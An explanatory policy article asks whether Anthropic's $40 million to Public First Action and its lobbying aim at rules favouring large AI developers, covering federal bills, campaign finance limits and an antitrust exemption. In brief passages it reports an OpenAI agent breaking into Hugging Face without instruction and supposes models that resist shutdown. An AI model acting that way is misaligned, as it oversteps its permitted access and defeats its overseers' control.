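# Does Anthropic's $40 million in policy spending seek rules that favor it over smaller AI rivals?

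## What is the dispute about?

Anthropic, the artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models, has given $40 million in two equal donations to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI regulation. It also lobbies Congress directly. In September 2026, some members of Congress warned that this money could lead to rules that protect large AI developers and drive smaller ones out of the market.

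Anthropic says it is spending the money because advanced AI is dangerous and the companies building it, including Anthropic, need binding rules. That could be true even if Anthropic also seeks an advantage over smaller rivals, since a company can fear its own technology and still profit from the law it proposes.

### The companies

Former OpenAI employees, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to Claude to businesses, programmers and the general public. Its main American competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. All of them can pay for the data centers and specialized chips needed to train the most capable models, and very few other companies can.

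The smaller companies in this argument have differing interests. Some startups train their own models on a fraction of a large developer's budget. Others download a published model and adapt it, for example for hospitals or law firms. Many more train no models and build their products on Claude or one of its competitors, which makes them customers of the large developers and sometimes also their rivals. A law about training would bind a startup that trains models, but its effect on a company that builds on Claude would be indirect, through the price and terms that Anthropic offers.

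Small AI businesses gained some organized support in Congress in mid-September. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding an Innovators Caucus for them. The caucus wants to start work on a federal framework for AI and bring small businesses into the policymaking, which suggests its founders thought those businesses had been missing from it.

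### Four terms

A *frontier model* is an AI model among the most capable of its time. A frontier model from two years ago may be unremarkable now, so legislators who want to regulate such models need a fixed threshold. They usually base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Legislators may then add a revenue test, such as $500 million a year, so that the heaviest duties fall only on a *large frontier developer*, which is a company that trains frontier models and has revenue above that amount.

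An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can then run or modify the model without the developer's help. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, and customers send their requests to computers that Anthropic controls. Open-weight models appeal to small companies, which can use them without paying to train their own. They are difficult for regulators because a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing it or monitor how people use it.

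*Preemption* means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It is a current issue in AI because several states have acted while Congress has not. A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026 shows how it could work. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated the use and deployment of models. Trahan's office said that the draft would displace a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, along with part of another on watermarking. It also said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Preemption makes a federal bill matter more to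 everyone who lobbies on it, because a company that dislikes the federal rules could not turn to the states for different ones.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry or firm gains control of the rules or the regulator, so that they serve it and not the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who depend on a few companies for technical knowledge may come to see the problem as those companies do. This is a particular risk in a field where most of the experts work for the firms. A company's support for a rule does not prove capture, because some rules benefit both the company and the public.

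### Why AI law became urgent in September 2026

Congress had discussed AI for years but done little about it. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023 and asked lawmakers for policies to go with it, but President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Little followed, as ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) recounts. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said in the article that Congress never does anything until it has a "holy heck moment."

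There was nearly one in the summer of 2026. AI *agents* are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code or using websites. In July an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models that developers can download, without anyone telling it to. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) describes his September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hawley called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behavior, and accused it of redacting important details. He asked the company 16 questions and gave it until October 1 to answer.

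At about the same time, an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly and warned that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade." The warning jolted lawmakers still on their summer break, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly about existential risk, and several new bipartisan proposals appeared within a week.

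Then the heads of the companies, Amodei, Altman and Musk, all asked for more government oversight, and Amodei also called for AI development to slow down. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the country needed mandatory national regulation based on models' capabilities, with testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. So Anthropic was not the only large developer asking Congress for binding rules that month, but its donations and Amodei's call for a slowdown made it an obvious target for anyone suspicious of the request.

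The White House was unmoved. In a September 14 post that Solender cites, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, and he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Trump expected strong rules to ruin the leading AI companies, whereas the lawmakers who accused Anthropic feared that the rules would entrench those companies.

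House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, largely deferred to the president and said that Congress should not "smother American innovation." He signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that on September 29, after Trump and several technology executives had met at the White House, Johnson was still promising "steady hands" and no legislation.

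### The federal bills

Three efforts matter most for this dispute. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most developed proposal. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the sponsors had split it off from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size. Franklin presented this tiering as a safeguard for smaller firms, saying in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that "not every AI developer should be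 regulated the same way." Obernolte and Trahan were still promoting the bill in mid-September, but Johnson had refused to act before the recess, so it would not get a floor vote before the election.

Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal's Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it, citing the summer's hacking incidents and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," but they did not get a date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed the bill among three Senate proposals with no timetable for a vote. The other two were Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's bill to require an AI "kill switch" and Vermont independent Bernie Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence.

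The third effort had the most powerful sponsors but no public text. Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, worked on it with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Cruz said it covered catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. On September 10 Gold quoted unnamed sources who thought it was the only bill with a chance before 2027 and that the senators might introduce it the following week. Gold also reported that frontier AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending comments on the draft to Senate and House staff. Such consultation is routine in Washington, and a committee could hardly write competent rules for frontier models without it. But it also let large developers respond to a text that a small company without a Washington office might not have seen.

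The optimism lasted less than three weeks. On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said he and Klobuchar did not yet agree on the bill, and any markup (the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill) would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. On October 7, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, released her own principles for AI regulation, which included a role for the federal government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

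### After the midterm elections

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both the House and the Senate, starting in January 2027. AI was a large issue in the campaign. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites this figure in urging the new majority to work in the open. Because the poll question combined AI with data centers, some of these voters may have been angry about their electricity bills and had no view about frontier models. Still, few politicians would see the result as a reason to ignore AI.

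Since then, much of the argument has taken place in the contest for Senate majority leader, in which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Schumer. On November 19 John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men to ask for a plan that the next leader could start on the first day. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) published, he calls for strong outside evaluation of AI models and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also asks the Senate to consider a select committee on AI and a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems advance without human direction. His letter bears directly on the charge against Anthropic because he also wants the Senate to examine how to promote competition and open-source innovation, and he evidently thinks this work belongs together with safety rules.

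Van Hollen responded with his own plan. According to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, he would move bipartisan AI bills through the Senate, create a joint committee of both chambers and give existing committees a stronger oversight role. He wants legislation that would require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the harm their products cause. He also said the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill aimed at dominant technology platforms, deserves the full Senate's attention.

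By November 20, Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). The party was making the same case for action in early December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported. The emphasis on next year suggests that few of them expected a law to pass in the lame-duck session. The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would then have to reintroduce them in chambers with new leaders and new committee chairs. Cantwell is in line to take over the Commerce Committee from Cruz.

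## Where did the $40 million go?

Anthropic gave all $40 million to Public First Action. The group's own spending is much harder to trace. For about two months after the first donation, most news coverage assumed the money would pay for election campaigns. Anthropic has since ruled that out.

### The two donations

Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million, for Public First Action, on February 12. It described the group as a new bipartisan organization founded and led by Republican and Democratic strategists, and said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Anthropic said it expected the group to pursue transparency requirements for frontier developers, a federal framework for AI, export controls on AI chips, and rules on the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also expected the group to oppose preemption of state laws unless Congress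 enacted stronger safeguards.

Anthropic donated the second $20 million on July 21. By then, Anthropic (2026) considered transparency insufficient. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine companies for unsafe practices and, as a last resort, block the release of dangerous models.

Public First Action also had other donors. On June 30 it said that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against super PACs that were spending against pro-regulation candidates. Anthropic had made only its first donation by then, which was less than a quarter of the total. Its second donation, in July, would raise the total above $100 million and Anthropic's share to just under two-fifths.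 Few organizations could ignore a donor of that size, but other donors had evidently given $60 million or more, and Public First Action does not have to name them.

### What the group and its super PACs may do

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit under the tax code. It may lobby without limit and run ads on political issues. It may also work for or against candidates, as long as this isn't its primary activity. Lawyers usually take that to mean that less than half of its spending can go to such work. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* (spring 2026), Public First Action might in practice have to stay well below half.

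A super PAC exists to spend money on elections. It can accept unlimited sums from individuals, companies and nonprofits, and it can run advertisements telling people how to vote. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Unlike a 501(c)(4) group, it has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). But if a 501(c)(4) group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC usually reports only the group's name, not the people who funded it.

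Public First Action has allied super PACs for both parties. In February, Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) mentioned one Democratic and one Republican super PAC. By spring, Transformer counted three: Public First, the Republican-aligned Defending Our Values, and the Democratic-aligned Jobs and Democracy. Each keeps its own accounts, so a donation to Public First Action reaches them only if Public First Action passes it on.

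When Transformer published its article, the three super PACs had reported spending $3.48 million. Their filings showed only one contribution from Public First Action, $50,000 to Defending Our Values. They contained very little about who had supplied the rest, though new quarterly reports were due that week.

### Did the money go to candidates?

In February, Reuters reported in *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) that the company would spend $20 million to back candidates who supported regulating the industry. Bloomberg Government gave the same account in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

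Reuters attributed this to Anthropic's announcement, in which the company did not promise money to any candidate. The reporters' impression is understandable, though, because the company had complained that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations that oppose these efforts" and said that Public First Action was working to fill the gap. Anyone who had followed Leading the Future, the super PAC campaigning for lighter regulation, would have expected a campaign fund for the other side. Anthropic also did not mention any restriction on election spending in the announcement.

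Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported in the spring that Anthropic had barred the use of its donation to influence federal elections, citing a company spokesperson. The spokesperson said the gift was only for Public First Action's work educating the public and promoting safe AI. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this before, even though several prominent articles had assumed the opposite.

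Anthropic explained the restriction only after Transformer asked whether the donation complied with campaign finance law, which prohibits government contractors from making political contributions. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The restriction may therefore have been a legal precaution more than a decision to stay out of electoral politics, although the spokesperson did not describe it that way.

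The wording changed again in July. When Anthropic announced the second donation, it said neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. In the spring it had mentioned only federal elections.

The difference could have mattered in Tennessee, where Reuters had named Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor, as one of the candidates Public First Action was backing. Because governor is a state office, a ban limited to federal elections would have let the group use Anthropic's money to support her, while the July wording would not. Anthropic presented the broader restriction as a condition of both donations, but did not explain why its spokesperson had earlier described a narrower one. None of these reports traced any of Anthropic's money to Blackburn's campaign.

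Even under the broader restriction, Public First Action can use the money to lobby Congress and state legislatures and to advertise for or against a bill. Ballot measures also appear to fall outside the ban, since they have no candidates. The group can probably praise a politician too, if it does so carefully. Transformer describes a Public First Action campaign telling viewers that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking them to call him and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. Because the advertisement did not tell anyone how to vote, it would not necessarily count as political activity under tax rules, though it would presumably still help a congressman facing reelection. Transformer did not establish whether Anthropic's money paid for the campaign.

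The ban on election spending only partly answers the accusation that Anthropic is trying to buy favorable rules. Anthropic gave its money for policy work such as lobbying and public campaigns, which are the most direct ways to change a bill. The ban does prevent company money from being used to defeat a lawmaker who votes against Anthropic's position.

### Could it free other money for elections?

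A donation for one purpose can free up money for another. If Public First Action had planned to spend general funds on a public education campaign, it could use Anthropic's donation instead and spend the general funds on elections. The donation would comply with Anthropic's restriction and still increase the amount available for candidates.

The tax rules make this effect larger. Suppose Public First Action has $60 million in unrestricted money from other donors and spends everything it raises. If election work has to stay below half of its spending, it can spend almost $30 million on elections. Adding Anthropic's $40 million, all of which has to go to education and policy, raises total spending to $100 million and the limit on election work to almost $50 million, which the group can pay entirely from the other donors' money. On these assumptions, Anthropic's contribution allows the group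 to spend up to $20 million more of other donors' money on elections, or 50 cents for each dollar from Anthropic.

That is an upper limit, and the real effect is probably smaller. The $60 million is a minimum based on the group's own fundraising claim, which may include money that the super PACs raised themselves. Other donors may have attached restrictions too. The group may also have to keep its election spending well below half, as Transformer suggested. Donors who mainly want to influence elections can give directly to a super PAC, which has no such ceiling, so Public First Action's election spending may have stayed far below the ceiling.

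The filings available in the spring show little sign of a large shift. About two months earlier, Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads Public First Action, had told the *New York Times* that his group had raised nearly $50 million. The super PACs' $3.48 million was small by comparison, and the only recorded transfer was $50,000. But most of the campaign was still to come. The group's spokesperson did not say how much of its money could go to elections when Transformer asked. The group's 2026 tax return should show what it spent on political campaigns, but the return is not due until May 2027 if the group uses the calendar year.

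Anthropic's name may have affected the election even if its money did not. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors believed that one of the richest AI companies was paying for its campaigns and might pay for more. A member of Congress deciding whether to support a safety bill would have had that in mind. Transformer had no direct evidence of what politicians thought, but its inference is plausible for the roughly two months when nobody corrected the record. It is less plausible after July, when Anthropic put the restriction in the first paragraph of its announcement.

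### Anthropic's own lobbying

Anthropic also employs lobbyists and must report its spending on them to Congress every quarter. This spending is separate from the $40 million and much smaller. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that it was $1.6 million in the first quarter, more than four times the $360,000 spent a year earlier. It rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter, the company's highest quarterly figure up to then, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

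| Federal lobbying, 2026 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million |

Anthropic therefore spent about $3.6 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The two donations to Public First Action came to about eleven times as much.

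Anthropic began expanding its lobbying well before the donations. The Washington Examiner reported that the company's lobbying spending had risen every quarter since the end of 2023, except for a dip from $1.18 million to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. By early 2026 Anthropic was outspending OpenAI, but it remained far behind the largest technology companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $5.3 million in the second quarter and paid 111 lobbyists. Microsoft spent about $3 million.

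Much of Anthropic's lobbying concerned things other than safety rules. In the first quarter, the company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how its models could be used in classified work, while Trump administration officials accused it of being "woke." In the second, its lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Lobbying reports list the issues a company worked on without giving an amount for each, but Anthropic must have spent less than the full $3.6 million on lobbying for frontier AI rules in those six months.

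The lawmakers made their accusation in the third quarter, which runs from July to September. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October review of the filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts that quarter's combined spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million. That was 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. Comparing this total with the earlier figures does not reveal Anthropic's part of the increase, because POGO and Issue One must be counting differently. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's numbers add up to $4.4 million.

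Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company in the third quarter, at $5.9 million. Judged by its lobbying budget alone, Anthropic would be a minor participant in what Congress does about AI. Its political spending stands out because of its donations to Public First Action.

### Amodei's personal gift

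In July, five days before Anthropic announced its second donation, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei had given $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. The money was his own, and the ban on contributions by government contractors applies to the company, not to executives giving as individuals.

Amodei's gift is much smaller than the company's donations, but it went to an organization that can spend it on elections, and Anthropic's restriction does not cover it. Critics who see the company and its chief executive as one political actor have a fair point here, since the gift supports the same cause and directly connects both to electoral spending.

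The two donations, six months of lobbying and Amodei's gift come to about $44.6 million. That total is misleading because it combines corporate money that cannot go to elections, lobbying on several unrelated subjects and a personal contribution to a super PAC.

### The other side's money

Leading the Future has more money than Public First Action and can use it more freely. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. By the spring, Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs had disclosed $50 million in donations but claimed to have raised $125 million. Part of the difference may have been pledges, or gifts that arrived after the last filing.

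Leading the Future's $125 million is about one and a half times Public First Action's $80 million at the end of June. The gap is wider for election spending, because at least $20 million of the $80 million came from Anthropic and could not go to campaigns. That leaves about $60 million, or about half of Leading the Future's total. The tax limit on a 501(c)(4) group's election work would reduce the usable amount further, except for any money the allied super PACs had raised themselves.

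Actual spending in the first half of the year was well below these totals. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found from FEC data that the two largest AI political committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June, an average of $1.1 million per candidate. The groups told CNBC they had raised more than $200 million, close to the sum of what Leading the Future and Public First Action had separately claimed. That left them most of their money for the remaining primaries and the general election.

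Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff to Trump, leads a 501(c)(4) group that said it planned to spend $100 million, though it also could not spend most of that on campaigns.

Transformer concluded in the spring that Public First Action might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger." That was a reasonable reading of the filings then, but it predated the group's June fundraising and Anthropic's second donation. Carson has always conceded that Leading the Future has far more money, but he argues that his side needs less because the public already agrees with it.

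Brendan Steinhauser, who campaigns for regulation as head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." He was exaggerating, since Public First Action had by then raised around $100 million, much of it from an AI company. But the opponents of regulation did have more money.

### New York's 12th district

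The two networks first opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in central Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI safety. By February 19, Leading the Future's side had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages attacking him. Public First Action's Democratic super PAC then spent $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

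Bores's opponents had spent about two and a half times as much as Public First Action's side, roughly the same ratio as in the money the two networks had raised nationally and could use for elections. These figures date from about four months before the June primary, so both sides had time to spend much more. Still, $450,000 was a large commitment for Public First Action's allies, about an eighth of what their three super PACs had reported spending by the time of Transformer's article.

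The race also shows why the restriction on Anthropic's donation caused so much confusion. Bloomberg Government described the super PAC supporting Bores as "backed by Anthropic" one week after the company announced its first gift. If the restriction applied from the beginning, none of that gift could have paid for the advertisements, so someone else must have paid for them. Voters could have learned little about who did from the federal filings available that spring, which showed no contribution from Public First Action to its Democratic super PAC.

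## What did members of Congress say?

There is little public record of members of Congress saying that Anthropic's $40 million would buy rules against its smaller rivals. In September 2026, several Republicans said they distrusted AI companies that were asking for regulation. One of them, Brad Knott, talked about large firms using government against their competitors, but his published remarks don't mention Anthropic or its donations. Senators did name Anthropic in two letters in October, but according to news coverage, their complaints were that the company was frightening people and that it had helped weaken a White House plan for testing AI models.

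Several separate accusations were mixed together that month. A member can believe the companies exaggerate the danger without having a view about startups, or worry about large labs forming a cartel and still want strict safety rules.

### Large firms and their competitors

Knott, a North Carolina Republican and former federal prosecutor, said during the House's last week in Washington before the midterm elections that he was skeptical of "people in big business who want to leverage big government to suppress competition." He compared the situation to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Apple calling for sweeping regulation of the whole technology sector (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). He also said that protecting AI for good would take "more than one option," apparently meaning more than one supplier.

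Of these statements, this one comes closest to the charge against Anthropic. Knott probably had the company in mind, since Amodei and Altman had both just called for slower development. But that would make OpenAI as much his target as Anthropic, and OpenAI's president was helping to fund the super PAC that opposes strict regulation. If Knott objected to every large developer that asked for rules, he cared little which side of the election their money supported.

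Knott also didn't identify a rule that would suppress competition. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require *large* frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Knott could argue that rules for large companies tend to reach small ones eventually, but he doesn't do so in his published remarks, which are best read as a warning about motives.

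### Ted Cruz's version from 2024

Ted Cruz made a much fuller version of the argument two years earlier, in July 2024. He was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which was about to vote on several AI bills, and he used his opening statement to explain how he thought the bills had come about. The text is in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

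In Cruz's account, wealthy AI entrepreneurs first describe their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous, and say the government must save them from themselves. Their companies then place former employees in Congress and the executive branch, where they write frameworks and bills on responsible AI. Finally, the companies applaud when the government creates a new bureaucracy. Cruz called this "a tale as old as time: regulatory capture." He expected the new rules to enrich consultants and contractors, protect large incumbents from competition and drive innovation to China.

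Cruz named no company, and his theory doesn't depend on political donations, because the influence he described comes through people who move from the companies into government. One of his premises, which the rest of his argument doesn't need, is weaker now. He said that the existential dangers were all theoretical and that nobody had seen such damage from AI. There has still been no existential catastrophe, but after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it was harder to dismiss the loss of control over AI systems as a story told by lobbyists.

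By September 2026 Cruz was negotiating an AI safety bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He had not necessarily changed his mind, since he had accepted "incremental and targeted" legislation in 2024 and the new bill was supposed to focus on catastrophic risks. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical and thought the result might let the industry police itself.

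The large developers disagreed about what they wanted from Congress, and Anthropic was unhappy with the Senate bill that seemed most likely to pass. That doesn't rule out Knott's suspicion, because a company that hoped to burden its rivals would also be disappointed by a weak bill. But these facts make it hard to argue that Anthropic had captured the Senate negotiations.

### "Something else going on there"

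Other Republicans questioned the warnings. Troy Downing of Montana, who was once a research scientist at New York University and founded an online calendar company, told Fox News Digital that there was "a false sense of urgency." He said any of the executives "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in his own company, "so there's something else going on there," but he did not say what. On September 23, Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) described Republicans as treating the warnings as a "blatant money grab." It also said they distrusted the largest AI companies but seemed to trust the technology. A politician who holds both views can reject the companies' warnings and the regulation they ask for.

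House Speaker Mike Johnson made a milder version of Downing's point at a press conference on September 15. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," and should slow down if they wanted to. He ruled out a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its lead over China.

Downing's question is fair to ask of Anthropic, which keeps releasing more capable models while warning about them. But his inference from it is weak. A developer that stops alone loses customers and researchers to those that continue, and the dangerous models still get built. In that position, a company would ask for a rule that binds everyone whether or not it was sincere, so Congress can't tell from the request alone whether Anthropic is.

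Some Republican reluctance had nothing to do with the companies' motives. Asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, Ralph Norman of South Carolina replied, "It's too complex a subject." Jimmy Patronis of Florida thought AI needed oversight and a kill switch but doubted that Congress had the expertise to guide an emerging technology. He preferred to repeal Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In the remarks that Prior quotes, neither man accused anyone of bad faith.

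### Would an antitrust exemption create a cartel?

Companies that wanted to follow Johnson's advice together would have an antitrust problem, because the law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to delay their next models could look like such an agreement, even if safety were the only reason. By September 19 the three companies already faced an antitrust suit accusing them and others of coordinating a slowdown, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

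In the summer, Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had proposed an exemption as an amendment to the annual defense policy bill. The wording is in the Congressional Record for July 13. Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), S. 5105. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed almost the same exemption in the House, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On September 17, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The headline refers only to an attempt, so the provision had apparently not stayed in.

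The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against China. Their chief example was *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers and gets much of the existing model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Chinese companies had reportedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill American models. If one American lab detects the pattern, the others would benefit from knowing about it, and the first half of the exemption would let them share such information.

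The second half is more relevant to the cartel charge because it would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, development, training or use of AI, if their only purpose was to reduce a security risk. The eligible risks extend beyond China to biological and cyber weapons, AI that resists human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of the other dangers. The July 13 amendment was narrower on this point. It covered exchanges of information and assistance for "coordinating strategies" but did not mention agreements.

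Suppose three labs discover that a new training method produces models that resist shutdown, and they agree not to release any such model for 60 days. Under the bill, they would first have to write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and what they planned to restrict, but they would not need to wait for permission. If they were sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served any other purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop them, and the exemption would not protect them if they failed to prove their purpose or if the government showed that the delay was likely to increase security risks overall.

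These limits are real, and the burden of proof in particular would make a sham agreement dangerous for the companies. But the protection against cartels is weaker than the sponsors' summaries suggest. Sen. Jim Banks's office said in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market allocation, monopolization and boycotts. In the bill, those prohibitions apply only to sharing information and assistance. The bill has no such list for agreements to delay or limit AI, and Banks's announcement doesn't mention that it allows them.

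The bill also doesn't confine these agreements to the companies' own models. Several labs might agree to cut off a startup whose product they considered dangerous, and then claim the exemption. The startup could sue, because the bill preserves private lawsuits over conduct that isn't exempt, and the labs would have to show they had no significant commercial motive. But the startup might have trouble finding out about the agreement, because the Justice Department would have to keep the companies' notices secret, even from people who requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

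A simple delay would threaten small companies less. If the leading labs alone agreed to wait, smaller developers would gain time to catch up. The leading labs could still benefit, since they would be under less pressure to replace their existing models and could earn money from them for longer, but most of the harm would fall on customers.

An antitrust exemption might even help some startups. Companies' lawyers find current law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms about security. Just Security noted that this uncertainty may be a bigger obstacle for startups, which can spend less on legal review. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had for years described antitrust law as a barrier to such cooperation, so Anthropic had an interest in such a change, whether or not it lobbied for this bill.

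Anthropic was not among the bill's listed supporters. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists Google as an endorser, along with several AI safety groups and technology trade associations. The House cosponsors included Obernolte, Trahan and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. All three also wanted binding safety rules and apparently saw no conflict between regulating the labs and letting them cooperate. The Trump administration criticized a broader exemption that AI companies had requested from Congress and federal regulators so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, it called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to protect the companies' position from competitors.

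### Members who distrusted the companies and wanted rules

Some members wanted to regulate the AI companies because they distrusted them. The clearest Republican example is Josh Hawley, who had called OpenAI reckless. His bill with Richard Blumenthal would require the Energy Department to set up a program to test advanced AI and assess the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it" so that it would continue.

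This approach addresses part of the capture argument. If government employees run the tests, developers have less control over what counts as a safe model. But the department would probably still need the developers' help to design the tests.

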